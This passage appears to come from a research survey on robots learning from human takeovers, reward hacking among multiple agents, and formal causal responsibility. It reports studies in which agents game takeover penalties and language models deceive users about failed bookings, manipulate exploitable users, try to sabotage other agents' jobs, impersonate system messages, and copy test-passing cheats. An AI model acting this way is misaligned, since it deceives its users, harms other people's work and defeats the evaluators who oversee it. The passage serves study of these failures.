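The corrections weren't very good either. An action taken during a takeover led to a path to the goal about 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for actions in demonstrations people recorded separately. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person stepped in. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections, so a robot that copied the corrections faithfully would learn many bad actions.

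### Rewarding the correction without rewarding the mistake

Q-OIL treats a correction as a hint about what to try. Each action the person takes during a takeover earns a small bonus on top of the ordinary reward for completing the task. As the robot improves and people take over less often, the bonus affects fewer steps and the task reward dominates.

The difficulty is that a takeover usually follows a mistake. Suppose the robot makes a bad move, the person corrects it, and the correction earns a bonus of 1. No other reward is in sight, and the discount is 0.9. An ordinary value update works backwards:

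$$Q(\text{correction}) = 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$$

$$Q(\text{bad move}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$$

The move that forced the takeover is now worth 0.9. A good move that leads to completing the task ten steps later, for a reward of 1, is worth only $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so the robot would learn to get into trouble to make someone take over.

RLIF's penalty works because learning passes it back to the earlier actions that led to the trouble. If the agent receives a bonus instead, the same mechanism credits the actions that made the rescue necessary.

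Teegavarapu and colleagues solve this by training two critics. The task critic learns from the task reward $r$ alone. The optimistic critic adds the bonus $b$ for the current action but takes all later value from the task critic:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) = r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) = r + b + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

In the example, the optimistic critic still values the correction at 1. But it values the bad move at $0 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0$, because the task critic is trained without the bonus. The robot's policy learns from the optimistic critic, which therefore reinforces the correction but not the bad move. In practice the separation isn't perfect, because raising a neural network's estimate for one action also raises its estimates for similar actions somewhat.

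The real experiments mostly used a bonus of 0.025 and a discount of 0.99. Even a bonus this small can cause trouble because a takeover lasts many steps. With a single critic, the discounted bonuses from a 50-step takeover would add up to about 0.99, nearly as much as the reward of 1 for completing the task.

Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 in simulation. The success rate barely changed with two critics, but with one critic it fell as the bonus grew. In a separate test on a small grid, a robot with a single critic came to overvalue the squares it had visited and got stuck before reaching the goal.

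The most demanding tests used a two-armed robot with a pretrained vision-language-action model. The comparison method, BC+RL, combines imitation of the corrections with reinforcement learning and is equivalent to Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero.

| Task | Success, BC+RL | Success, Q-OIL | Steps under human control, BC+RL | Steps under human control, Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a bag's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
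| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The bottle results come from 30 attempts and the coffee results from only 10, so the coffee difference is seven successes against three. On three other tasks with a single real arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than the alternatives', with almost 30% less human effort, but one person supervised all the training.

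Four people also supervised six methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL did best, and RLIF failed to learn in the time allowed. That failure contrasts with the 20-minute peg insertion, though the tasks and training budgets were different. When Teegavarapu and colleagues repeated the comparison with simulated supervisors, the ranking of the methods depended on what made the supervisor step in. Only the simulated supervisor that reacted to stalled progress reproduced the ranking from real people. The quality of the corrections also mattered. HG-DAgger was competitive when the simulated supervisor was perfect, and Q-OIL's advantage was largest with the weakest supervisors.

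### Avoiding takeovers is not the same as doing the task

RLIF trains a robot to avoid takeovers and hopes that it will learn the task as a result. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, worked out when this is justified. They describe a policy by $d(s,a)$, the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps discounted. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the chance that the supervisor steps in at that point, the policy's takeover rate is

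$$\mathcal{I}(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

The possible values of $d$ form a many-sided solid, and because the takeover rate is a weighted sum, the policies with the lowest rate make up one of its faces, edges or corners. If the supervisor steps in whenever the robot doesn't take the best action, only the best policy has the lowest rate, but if the supervisor objects to only one dangerous action, a vast number of policies avoid takeovers equally well, and many of them are useless.

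They demonstrated this with Lunar Lander, the game from the copilot studies. A simulated supervisor stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid these interventions by staying away from the ground, so the craft never landed.

Their own method, RIFT, starts from a policy that already has some skill at the task, such as one trained on demonstrations. It penalises both takeovers and departures from the starting policy, so the robot favours ways of avoiding takeovers that resemble what it was already doing. In a different Lunar Lander test, the supervisor objected to any action that was clearly worse than the best one, but sometimes reacted late.

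| Delay before the supervisor reacts | Successful landings, RLIF | Successful landings, RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 62% | 99% |
| 8 steps | 27% | 100% |
| 32 steps | 1% | 99% |
| 64 steps | 2% | 99% |

When a takeover is delayed, RLIF's penalty comes further from the mistake, and its success rate falls sharply. RIFT's success rate barely falls, but this is mostly because its starting policy provides information that the takeovers can't. Pronovost and colleagues confirmed this with a starting policy trained only on the takeover signal. That policy landed the craft in nearly half of its attempts, and RIFT didn't meaningfully improve it. They also proved that no rule for choosing among the remaining policies works for every task. All of their supervisors were simulated and could only stop the craft, so it is unclear how much RIFT would help with real people.

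One of their side experiments shows how easily a designer can accidentally give the craft a reason to avoid takeovers. They set the penalty for takeovers to zero but had the learning algorithm treat each takeover as the end of the game. The craft still learned to avoid takeovers, and its success rate collapsed. If the craft could still expect a reward of 5 after the next step, ending the game there would remove $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ at a discount of 0.9, which acts as a penalty. The remedy is to stop the recording at a takeover but still count the estimated value of the state that would have come next. As with Q-learning and the choice of which action to log, the incentive comes from a bookkeeping decision that does not appear in the reward function.

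### Does a falling takeover rate mean a better agent?

The takeover rate is the share of steps, or of attempts, in which a person takes control. It's easy to measure and often falls as a robot improves. Luo and colleagues saw this in the pen task, where the success rate rose as takeovers became rarer. But the rate can also be low when an agent fails, as it was for the lander that never landed.

The rate also depends on the supervisor. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to step in as a comparison between what the person would do and what they expect the robot to do:

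$$P(\text{takeover}) = \Phi\big(Q_{\text{person}} - Q_{\text{robot, expected}} - c\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function, which turns any number into a probability, and $c$ is the effort of stepping in. Suppose the person's action is better than the robot's expected action by 1. For the same robot, the chance of a takeover is 69% if stepping in is easy ($c = 0.5$), 16% if the controls are across the room ($c = 2$), and 31% if the controls are close but the person has come to believe that the robot will do as well as they would.

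Whether a person takes over also depends on the stakes. Korkmaz and Bıyık point out that someone is more likely to stop a robot arm heading for a glass jar than one heading for a plastic jar. A robot that moves from a kitchen full of glass to one full of plastic will therefore have fewer takeovers, even if it has learned nothing. They also argue that a decision *not* to step in suggests that the robot's behaviour was good enough. This is reasonable if the person is watching closely and can take over easily, but neither condition can be checked from a log that records only takeovers.

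Another possibility is that something else has taken over the person's job. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, trained a robot arm on five tasks, with a scheduler that could hand control to either of two automated assistants. People controlled only 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54.03% under HIL-SERL, an established method that relies on human corrections. But people and assistants together controlled 56.04% of the steps, so the robot got about as much help as under HIL-SERL, almost all of it from software.

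Lin and colleagues' results also show that fewer takeovers don't guarantee a better policy. In a ring-moving task, a method called AutoSERL needed human control in 17.07% of steps and ended with a success rate of 53.33%, while HIL-SERL needed it in 39.15% of steps and ended with a success rate of 83.33%.

A robot's performance without help shows whether it has improved. Lin and colleagues' scheduler regularly withholds its assistants for a while and measures how far the robot gets. In the ring task, the share of time the robot's own policy was in control rose from 36% to 91%, while its success rate in separate tests rose from zero to 88.33%. Without those tests, the increase in control time would show only that the scheduler was choosing the policy more often.

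Unassisted tests aren't always possible, since a supervisor can't let a car drift off the road to see whether it would have recovered. In that case, a fall in the takeover rate is better evidence of improvement if the supervisors, tasks, controls and automated help have all stayed the same. It is weakest when training penalised takeovers, because the robot has then learned to lower the same rate that the evaluator is measuring.

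## How does reward hacking change when others act in the same environment?

A lander that avoids takeovers by never landing is hacking its reward, which it can do only because its environment includes a supervisor. When others act in the same environment, an agent can get unearned reward in four main ways: influencing the person who acts or gives the rating, interfering with another agent's work, benefiting from work it didn't do, or copying a cheat that a teammate used without being penalized.

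### Influencing the person who gives the rating

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the agent can see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the agent mentioned the error. After training, the agent often claimed that the booking had gone through or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

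In another setting, the user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If the user tries it and enjoys it, the agent gets better ratings later in the conversation. The agent learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the harmful action. A reward based on the state of the world, as in τ²-Bench, would catch the false booking but would be less useful here, because the user did smoke and did enjoy it.

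Williams and colleagues first trained an agent with simulated users who all gave ratings it could exploit. They then made only 2% of users exploitable in a setting that resembled therapy, and the agent learned to identify them. Suppose that 98 of 100 users approve only of honest advice and the other two approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone honest advice gets 98 approvals and giving everyone encouragement gets 2, but an agent that can tell the users apart can get all 100. An auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with the exploitable users.

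Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the agent from lying about bookings, but the agent learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

These users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that the smoking setup is unrealistic, but there is now some evidence from real users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with Claude flagged for moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got thumbs-up ratings more often than the baseline. This shows that real ratings can reward harmful influence, though not that training has taught Claude to exploit them. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising models for people's well-being, cites OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as a sign that the problem isn't rare.

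A flattering model hasn't necessarily learned to flatter in order to get good ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Before any training on people's preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. To show that a model learned to flatter to get good ratings, a researcher needs to compare it with the same model before preference training.

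An agent can also gain reward by influencing others when nobody rates it. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes customer-service agents trained with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user and a reward that depended only on a database. An agent trained with a very predictable version of this user earned more reward than one trained with a more varied version. But when GPT-4.1 was the user on τ²-Bench's retail tasks, the first agent's score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. It didn't fall when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the user. The paper's explanation is that the agent had learned phrases that drew hints or favourable replies from the DeepSeek-V3.2 user. The scores fit that explanation, but they would also fit ordinary overfitting to one user's way of talking.

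### Interfering with another agent's work

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, put two agents on a small computing cluster reserved for a limited time. The first agent had six 18-minute jobs, which filled the whole reservation. The second had six 3-minute jobs queued behind them and would finish none unless the first gave up a slot. The instructions didn't mention sharing, competing or protecting one's own work. Five models played both roles in every combination, with 20 runs per combination and 500 in total.

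The agents made 153 attempts to cancel, delay or otherwise alter each other's jobs, and the cluster's permissions blocked all of them. Each model's published hacking rate also counts tampering with its own jobs, such as rewriting their code. Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted a hack in 61% of its runs as the second agent and 18% as the first. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3 never exceeded 11% in either role. Together, these four made only 51 hacking attempts of any kind, so at least 102 of the 153 were Gemini's.

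Gemini also sent ten messages that impersonated the system and told the other agent to cancel its jobs, but the recipients generally recognised them as fakes. Ordinary requests seem to have worked better. Four models asked for a slot in most of their runs as the second agent, and they got the first agent to give up 21 to 28% of its jobs on average. Grok asked in only 23% of its runs and got the first agent to give up 9.9%.

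The permissions blocked agents from cancelling a rival's jobs, so those jobs ended up in the same state whether an agent had tried to cancel them or had waited. An evaluator who looked only at the outcome would have missed all 153 attempts. The permissions didn't stop agents from altering their own jobs, however, and Cassel and colleagues had to exclude 46 runs whose results failed their validity checks.

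Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave agents more power over each other. Each agent served a different researcher, and all of them shared an overnight budget for running AI models. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Claude Sonnet 5 and never for Claude Opus 5. (A language model judged whether the other agent had consented.)

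Runs with this kind of interference usually produced more value for the group than other runs of the same scenario. A developer who trained the agents on the group's result might therefore reinforce the interference, even though some researchers lost jobs they had never agreed to give up.

### Benefiting from other people's work

An agent with a shared reward can free-ride, like the support agent that does nothing while the customer fixes the phone. The incentive to free-ride grows with the size of the team. Suppose any one agent can fix a fault for a shared reward of 1, each of the others tries half the time, and trying reduces an agent's own reward by 0.1. With one teammate, trying raises the chance of a fix by 0.5, so it's worthwhile. With four teammates, it raises the chance by only $0.5^4 \approx 0.06$, so the agent gets more reward by doing nothing.

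Paliskara and colleagues observed something similar in the shared-budget setting. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four acted at least once, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The number of active agents per team went from about 2.6 to 1.6 for Sonnet 5 and from about 3.3 to 4 for GPT-5.6-sol, so most of the additional agents did nothing.

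Paliskara and colleagues suggest that no agent took responsibility for setting priorities. The idleness isn't clear evidence of free-riding, because each agent had its own researcher's jobs to run and would gain little from others' work if it never started them. To show free-riding, an evaluator would have to check whether the idle agents' users benefited.

### How a group can do worse when nobody cheats

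In each of their four settings, Paliskara and colleagues compared a team of separate agents with a single agent that served every user. The table shows three of these settings. Agents in the teams could message each other. The clinic figures are for patients whose information arrived over several calls.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
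|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of best possible value) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code (share of best possible value) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar (urgent and displaced patients both booked) | 84.6% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants made a joint booking or food order in which one user had a special request. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In nearly all the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it, but the message reached that agent's context in time in only 47 to 67% of those runs.

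Paliskara and colleagues then repeated the failed runs with a rule that blocked checkout while messages were unread. Opus 5 teams honoured 73.1% of the requests, compared with 45.5% when the runs were repeated without the rule. Many of the failures were therefore due to how the platform delivered messages, and an evaluator would be wrong to attribute them to selfishness.

Clearer instructions also raised the Opus 5 teams' success in the clinic, from 70.5% to 95.3% across all scenarios. These instructions told each agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish before hanging up. The single agent reached 84.3% without them.

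### Copying a cheat that a teammate got away with

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass the tests. To follow the rules, an agent had to either report the faulty test or hand in a correct solution that didn't pass it.

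In most experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests. The results below are all for GPT-5.6-luna. They come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
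| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a warning in the team chat | 82% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat, and a warning in the team chat | 20% |

Agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission, since changing only the label on the same cheat had a large effect. But a third of them copied a cheat that the reviewer had nearly always rejected, which permission doesn't explain. The cheat also showed them how to pass a test that no correct solution could pass.

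In teams that started with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else do it. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and showed every agent the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Over three rounds, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Only the planted cheater's neighbours were chosen at random to see a cheat, so this is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments with planted records.

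Cheating could carry over to new problems. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, also found that cheats spread between agents, but the models behaved very differently than in Vaid's experiments. They trained small open models until those models cheated, then showed other models some of the successful submissions. With the more contagious of two cheats, a file that makes failed tests look like passes, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52 to 85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples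 it saw, and GPT-5.5 cheated in less than 1%. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, while every OpenAI model tested did so readily after seeing an accepted cheat.

The two studies involved different models and different cheats, so neither gives a general ranking. Results from first attempts can also mislead. After GPT-5.5's first submission failed and it received the error messages, it cheated in 14.5% of cases with three examples and 24.9% with ten.

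Hu and colleagues worked out when a rare cheat should spread along a chain of agents that each learn from the last one's successful work. On average, the share of successful submissions that cheat is multiplied at each step by about

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

Here $k$ is the number of examples each agent sees, $\theta_1$ is its chance of cheating when exactly one example is a cheat, and $u_0$ is its success rate when none are. Suppose an agent sees five examples and cheats 10% of the time when one is a cheat. If it solves 80% of tasks when it sees no cheats, $\mathcal{R} = 5 \times 0.1 / 0.8 \approx 0.6$, and cheating dies out. If it solves only 25%, $\mathcal{R} = 2$, and cheating doubles at each step while it's still rare. Cheating spreads more easily on hard tasks because there are fewer honest successes to dilute the cheats. In some chains on hard tasks, cheating continued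 long after the original cheater had gone.

Cheating can also distort how a team divides its work. Hu and colleagues had a coordinating agent assign tasks based on past results, and several models in this role chose the cheating agent more often than an honest agent with the same name and description. The cheating agent's record looked better because its cheats had passed the tests.

### Who should answer for a copied cheat?

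The developer of a model that copies a teammate's cheat still bears some responsibility. Vaid's agents all had a rule against cheating and a permitted way to report the faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, so seeing a cheat doesn't force an agent to copy it.

The first cheat still matters. In one experiment, adding a single accepted cheat by a teammate to the record raised GPT-5.6-luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96% and GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86%. At most 44 of every 96 cheats by GPT-5.6-luna would have happened anyway, so the teammate's cheat was needed for at least 54% of them. For GPT-4.1, it was needed for at least about 90%. The teammate's cheat therefore explains much more of GPT-4.1's cheating than of GPT-5.6-luna's.

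Whoever runs the system probably bears most of the responsibility for the spread of cheating, because they choose what the check accepts and what other agents see. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. Removing only the first cheater may achieve little, as Hu and colleagues' chains show. Review before release blocked most cheats in their experiments, but the reviewing models also rejected some genuine solutions.

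An agent may write a cheat that another agent thought of. Hu and colleagues also had a cheating model write plans for honest models to turn into code. Llama-3.3-70B cheated on 16% of problems in a single attempt when given these plans, and never when the planner was honest. A log of who wrote the code would list only Llama, although the idea was in the plan.

### When a penalty makes an agent undo other people's changes

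A reward designer can also make the opposite mistake and charge an agent for changes that other people made. To stop an agent from breaking things on its way to a goal, a designer might penalise changes to the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward as

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\,d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the world has moved from that baseline, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Their preferred $d$ is the average loss of reachability, which is how much harder it is, on average, to reach each possible state from the current state than from the baseline.

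The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal, which it can reach just as quickly without touching the dish. Suppose the dish is uneaten in four of ten possible states. Once the customer eats it, those four states can never be reached again, so $d = 0.4$, and with $\beta = 30$ the agent loses 12 points per step. If the agent takes the dish off the belt and could still put it back, it loses nothing, so the penalty gives it a reason to take away the customer's food.

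In the experiment, the agent with this penalty took the dish. On a scale where 0 is taking the dish and 1 is the desired behaviour, it scored 0 with the penalty and 0.8 with no penalty.

An alternative is to compare the world with the inaction baseline, the state it would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent earns a reward of 50 for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase now counts as a deviation from the baseline. If the penalty is 2 points per step for 18 steps, keeping the vase safe leaves a total of 14. If the agent puts the vase back and it breaks after three steps, the penalty stops and the total is 44. The agent did put the vase back on the belt under most versions of the penalty.

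| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | agent takes the customer's dish | vase stays safe |
| Agent never acted | customer eats | agent usually rescues the vase, then lets it break |
| Agent skipped only its latest action | customer eats | vase stays safe |

The last baseline, stepwise inaction, avoids both problems. It penalises each change only once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by reversing a change later. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, the designer also has to predict what will happen next with and without the action.

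Krakovna and colleagues made these predictions with a perfect simulator, but a phone company has no perfect model of its customers. Suppose a support agent asks a customer to erase their phone, and the customer does so. The agent receives no penalty for the lost data if the company's model predicts that the customer would have erased the phone anyway, and the full penalty if it predicts that they would have left it alone.

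## When does one actor's choice count as the cause of a joint outcome?

Whether to penalise a support agent for a customer's erased phone depends on what the customer would have done otherwise. The but-for test of causation makes the same comparison, counting an action as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. This is the standard test in law, as Halpern notes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), but it doesn't always identify a cause.

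In a strict version of the phone repair, mobile data works if and only if the agent enables roaming and the customer switches off airplane mode. If both act, each act is a but-for cause of the success. If only the customer fails to act, that omission is a but-for cause of the failure. But if neither acts, neither omission is a but-for cause, because mobile data would still not have worked if just one of them had acted.

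The same problem arises in automated analysis. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), a paper on failures in teams of language-model agents, defines a decisive error as a step whose correction would have turned failure into success. By this definition, a run with two independent fatal mistakes has no decisive error, because the run would still fail if only one were corrected.

### The repair as a set of equations

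A structural causal model makes these "what if" questions precise. Let $A$ be 1 if the agent enables roaming, $C$ be 1 if the customer switches off airplane mode, and $W$ be 1 if mobile data works:

$$A = u_A, \qquad C = u_C, \qquad W = \min(A, C)$$

The terms $u_A$ and $u_C$ stand for everything outside the model that led each party to act or not. In the failed call, both are 0. A causal intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. Setting only $A$ to 1 gives $W = \min(1,0) = 0$, so the phone stays dead, while setting both $A$ and $C$ to 1 gives $W = 1$.

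Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models in 2001 to extend the but-for test, and Halpern simplified their definition in 2015. In the simplified version, a set of choices is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The choices and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing the choices would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at the values they actually had.
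3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Neither the agent's omission nor the customer's meets the second condition alone, because changing one while holding the other fixed would not prevent the failure. The two omissions together meet all three conditions, so the pair is the cause of the failure and each omission is *part* of a cause.

Under the 2001 definition, each omission is a cause by itself, because the analyst may suppose that the customer had switched off airplane mode, in which case the agent's omission would have been decisive. But if we allow such suppositions, we can end up with too many causes. In Halpern's example, a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. If we add a third candidate who gets no votes, the two people who voted for the runner-up become causes of the victory. The 2015 definition doesn't count them as causes.

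Holding variables at their actual values also solves an old puzzle. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her throw isn't a but-for cause, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause and his isn't. The same reasoning applies to an automatic brake that stops a car just before the driver would have.

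### How the choice of variables changes the answer

The solution works only if the model includes a variable for whose rock hit the bottle, because variables for the throws alone don't distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's.

A small addition to the phone model shows how much this matters. Let $S$ be 1 if airplane mode is the *only* fault, and suppose that the repair fails if the agent doesn't act or if $S = 1$. This model gives the same results as the first for every combination of acts. In the failed call, $S$ is 0 because roaming is off too. If we hold $S$ at 0 and have the agent enable roaming, the phone works, so the agent's omission is now a cause by itself and the customer's omission isn't part of any cause.

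The same variable with the roles reversed would make the customer the only cause. Halpern makes the same point with a forest fire and considers this dependence on the choice of variables an advantage, since the variables indicate what the analyst cares about. It is less attractive when a company models its own agent's failures, because the company could change who counts as the cause by choosing different variables, without misstating any facts.

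One possible safeguard is to exclude far-fetched comparisons. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argued that equations alone don't determine causes and added information about what is normal. An analyst could reject the comparison above because airplane mode is the only fault left and yet $S$ is 0, which contradicts the meaning of $S$. But the same rule would exclude the case in which Billy throws accurately and misses, which we needed to identify Suzy's throw as the cause.

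### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a number, building on the 2001 definition. The degree of responsibility of a choice that is a cause is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes it would take to make the choice decisive. A choice that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. When neither party acts in the strict repair, one change by the customer would make the agent's omission decisive, so $k = 1$ and the agent's degree is 1/2.

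| Who acts | Mobile data | Agent's degree | Customer's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | fails | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Agent only | fails | 0 | 1 |
| Customer only | fails | 1 | 0 |
| Both | works | 1 | 1 |

The degrees in the last row add up to 2, so they don't divide a fixed total as Shapley values do. They measure how close each choice came to being decisive. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each winning vote has a degree of 1. Each actor's responsibility therefore shrinks in large groups. If a repair needs ten acts and nobody does anything, each of the ten actors has a degree of only 1/10.

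These degrees depend on what happened, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. Chockler and Halpern define *blame* as the degree of responsibility an actor should have expected given what it knew before acting. They give the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, none of whom knows who has the only live bullet. The marksman with that bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

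Suppose that neither party acts in the phone repair, and that the agent's information beforehand gave an 80% chance that roaming was already on. If it was off, the customer was equally likely to switch off airplane mode or leave it on. The agent's blame for doing nothing is

$$0.8 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.15$$

If the agent had looked up the account, it would have known that roaming was off, and its blame for doing nothing would have been $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.75$. Its degree of responsibility is 1/2 in both cases. Which blame figure to use depends on whether the agent should have looked. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same question for a doctor who doesn't know about a drug's well-documented side effects. They don't offer either number as a measure of moral responsibility, which would also depend on intentions and the available alternatives.

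### When one actor reacts to another

In the strict repair, each party's decision was independent of the other's. Suppose instead that the customer switches off airplane mode whenever the agent asks, and treat enabling roaming and asking as a single choice. An agent that does neither is then a but-for cause of the failure, with a degree of 1. Under the 2015 definition, the customer's omission is no longer part of a cause, because changing the agent's choice alone would prevent the failure. But the customer's degree stays at 1/2 because it is based on the 2001 definition, under which the analyst can still suppose that the agent had acted.

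To account for how actors react to one another's choices, Triantafyllou and colleagues turned the Dec-POMDP into a structural causal model. Every state, observation and action is a fixed function of earlier variables and a noise term. By keeping the noise terms from a particular run fixed, an analyst can change one action and replay the rest of the run, including the other actors' reactions. The model also includes each actor's information state, which is what the actor bases its next decision on.

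They then showed that reactions cause problems for both standard definitions. In their first example, an assassin has two opportunities to poison a victim's water and always does so unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first opportunity and does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. Removing only the first poisoning wouldn't save the victim, because the assassin would then use the second opportunity. Preventing the death requires fixing both actions at "don't poison", so the but-for test counts the assassin's *not* poisoning the water the second time as part of the cause of death.

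Their first added condition, counterfactual eligibility, rules this out. An action can be part of a cause only if the actor would have had the same information at that point in the altered run. The assassin saw poisoned water at the second opportunity but would have seen clean water in the altered run. The second action is therefore a contingency, a background change needed for the comparison but not itself a cause.

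In the other example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the victim's water or wine. The assassin watches and poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, we can keep the poison in the wine and move the antidote there, which saves the victim. The bodyguard's choice therefore counts as a cause of death, even though the assassin would have killed the victim whichever drink the bodyguard chose. Adding normality doesn't help, because if we exclude comparisons in which the assassin poisons the protected drink, nothing counts as a cause under the definition.

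The second condition, actual cause-witness minimality, requires the cause and its contingency *together* to be as small as possible. Changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so a larger set that also includes the bodyguard's action is not minimal.

Their new definition satisfies both conditions and works in three steps:

1. Find a minimal set of actions whose replacement would have changed the outcome.
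2. Work out what each actor would have known at those points in the altered run.
3. Count the actions whose actors would have had the same information as the cause, and the rest as the contingency.

This method identifies the first poisoning as the cause in the first example and the assassin's poisoning of the wine as the cause in the second. It doesn't solve the older puzzle in which the assassin poisons the coffee only because it contains an antidote, and the man survives. The minimal set in that case is removing the antidote while keeping the poison. The bodyguard's information is unchanged, so the antidote still counts as a cause of survival unless the analyst adds a rule about normality.

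### Why a backup plan should not reduce responsibility

When each actor takes several actions, each cause has a fraction for each actor, which is the number of the actor's own actions in the cause divided by the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency. The actor's Chockler-Halpern degree of responsibility is the highest of these fractions.

Under this measure, a backup plan lowers an assassin's degree of responsibility. An assassin who would have poisoned the water only once has a degree of 1, while one who would have tried again has a degree of 1/2, because the second attempt adds an action to the contingency. Similarly, a support agent that issues a wrong refund would have a lower degree if it would have repeated the mistake later.

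Triantafyllou and colleagues leave the actor's own contingency actions out of the denominator, which gives both assassins a degree of 1. An actor therefore can't lower its share by having a policy that would have made more mistakes. They also average over all the causes instead of using only the highest fraction, since an actor with many ways to change the outcome had more power over it. The analyst has to choose the weights for this average.

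### What happened in a card game

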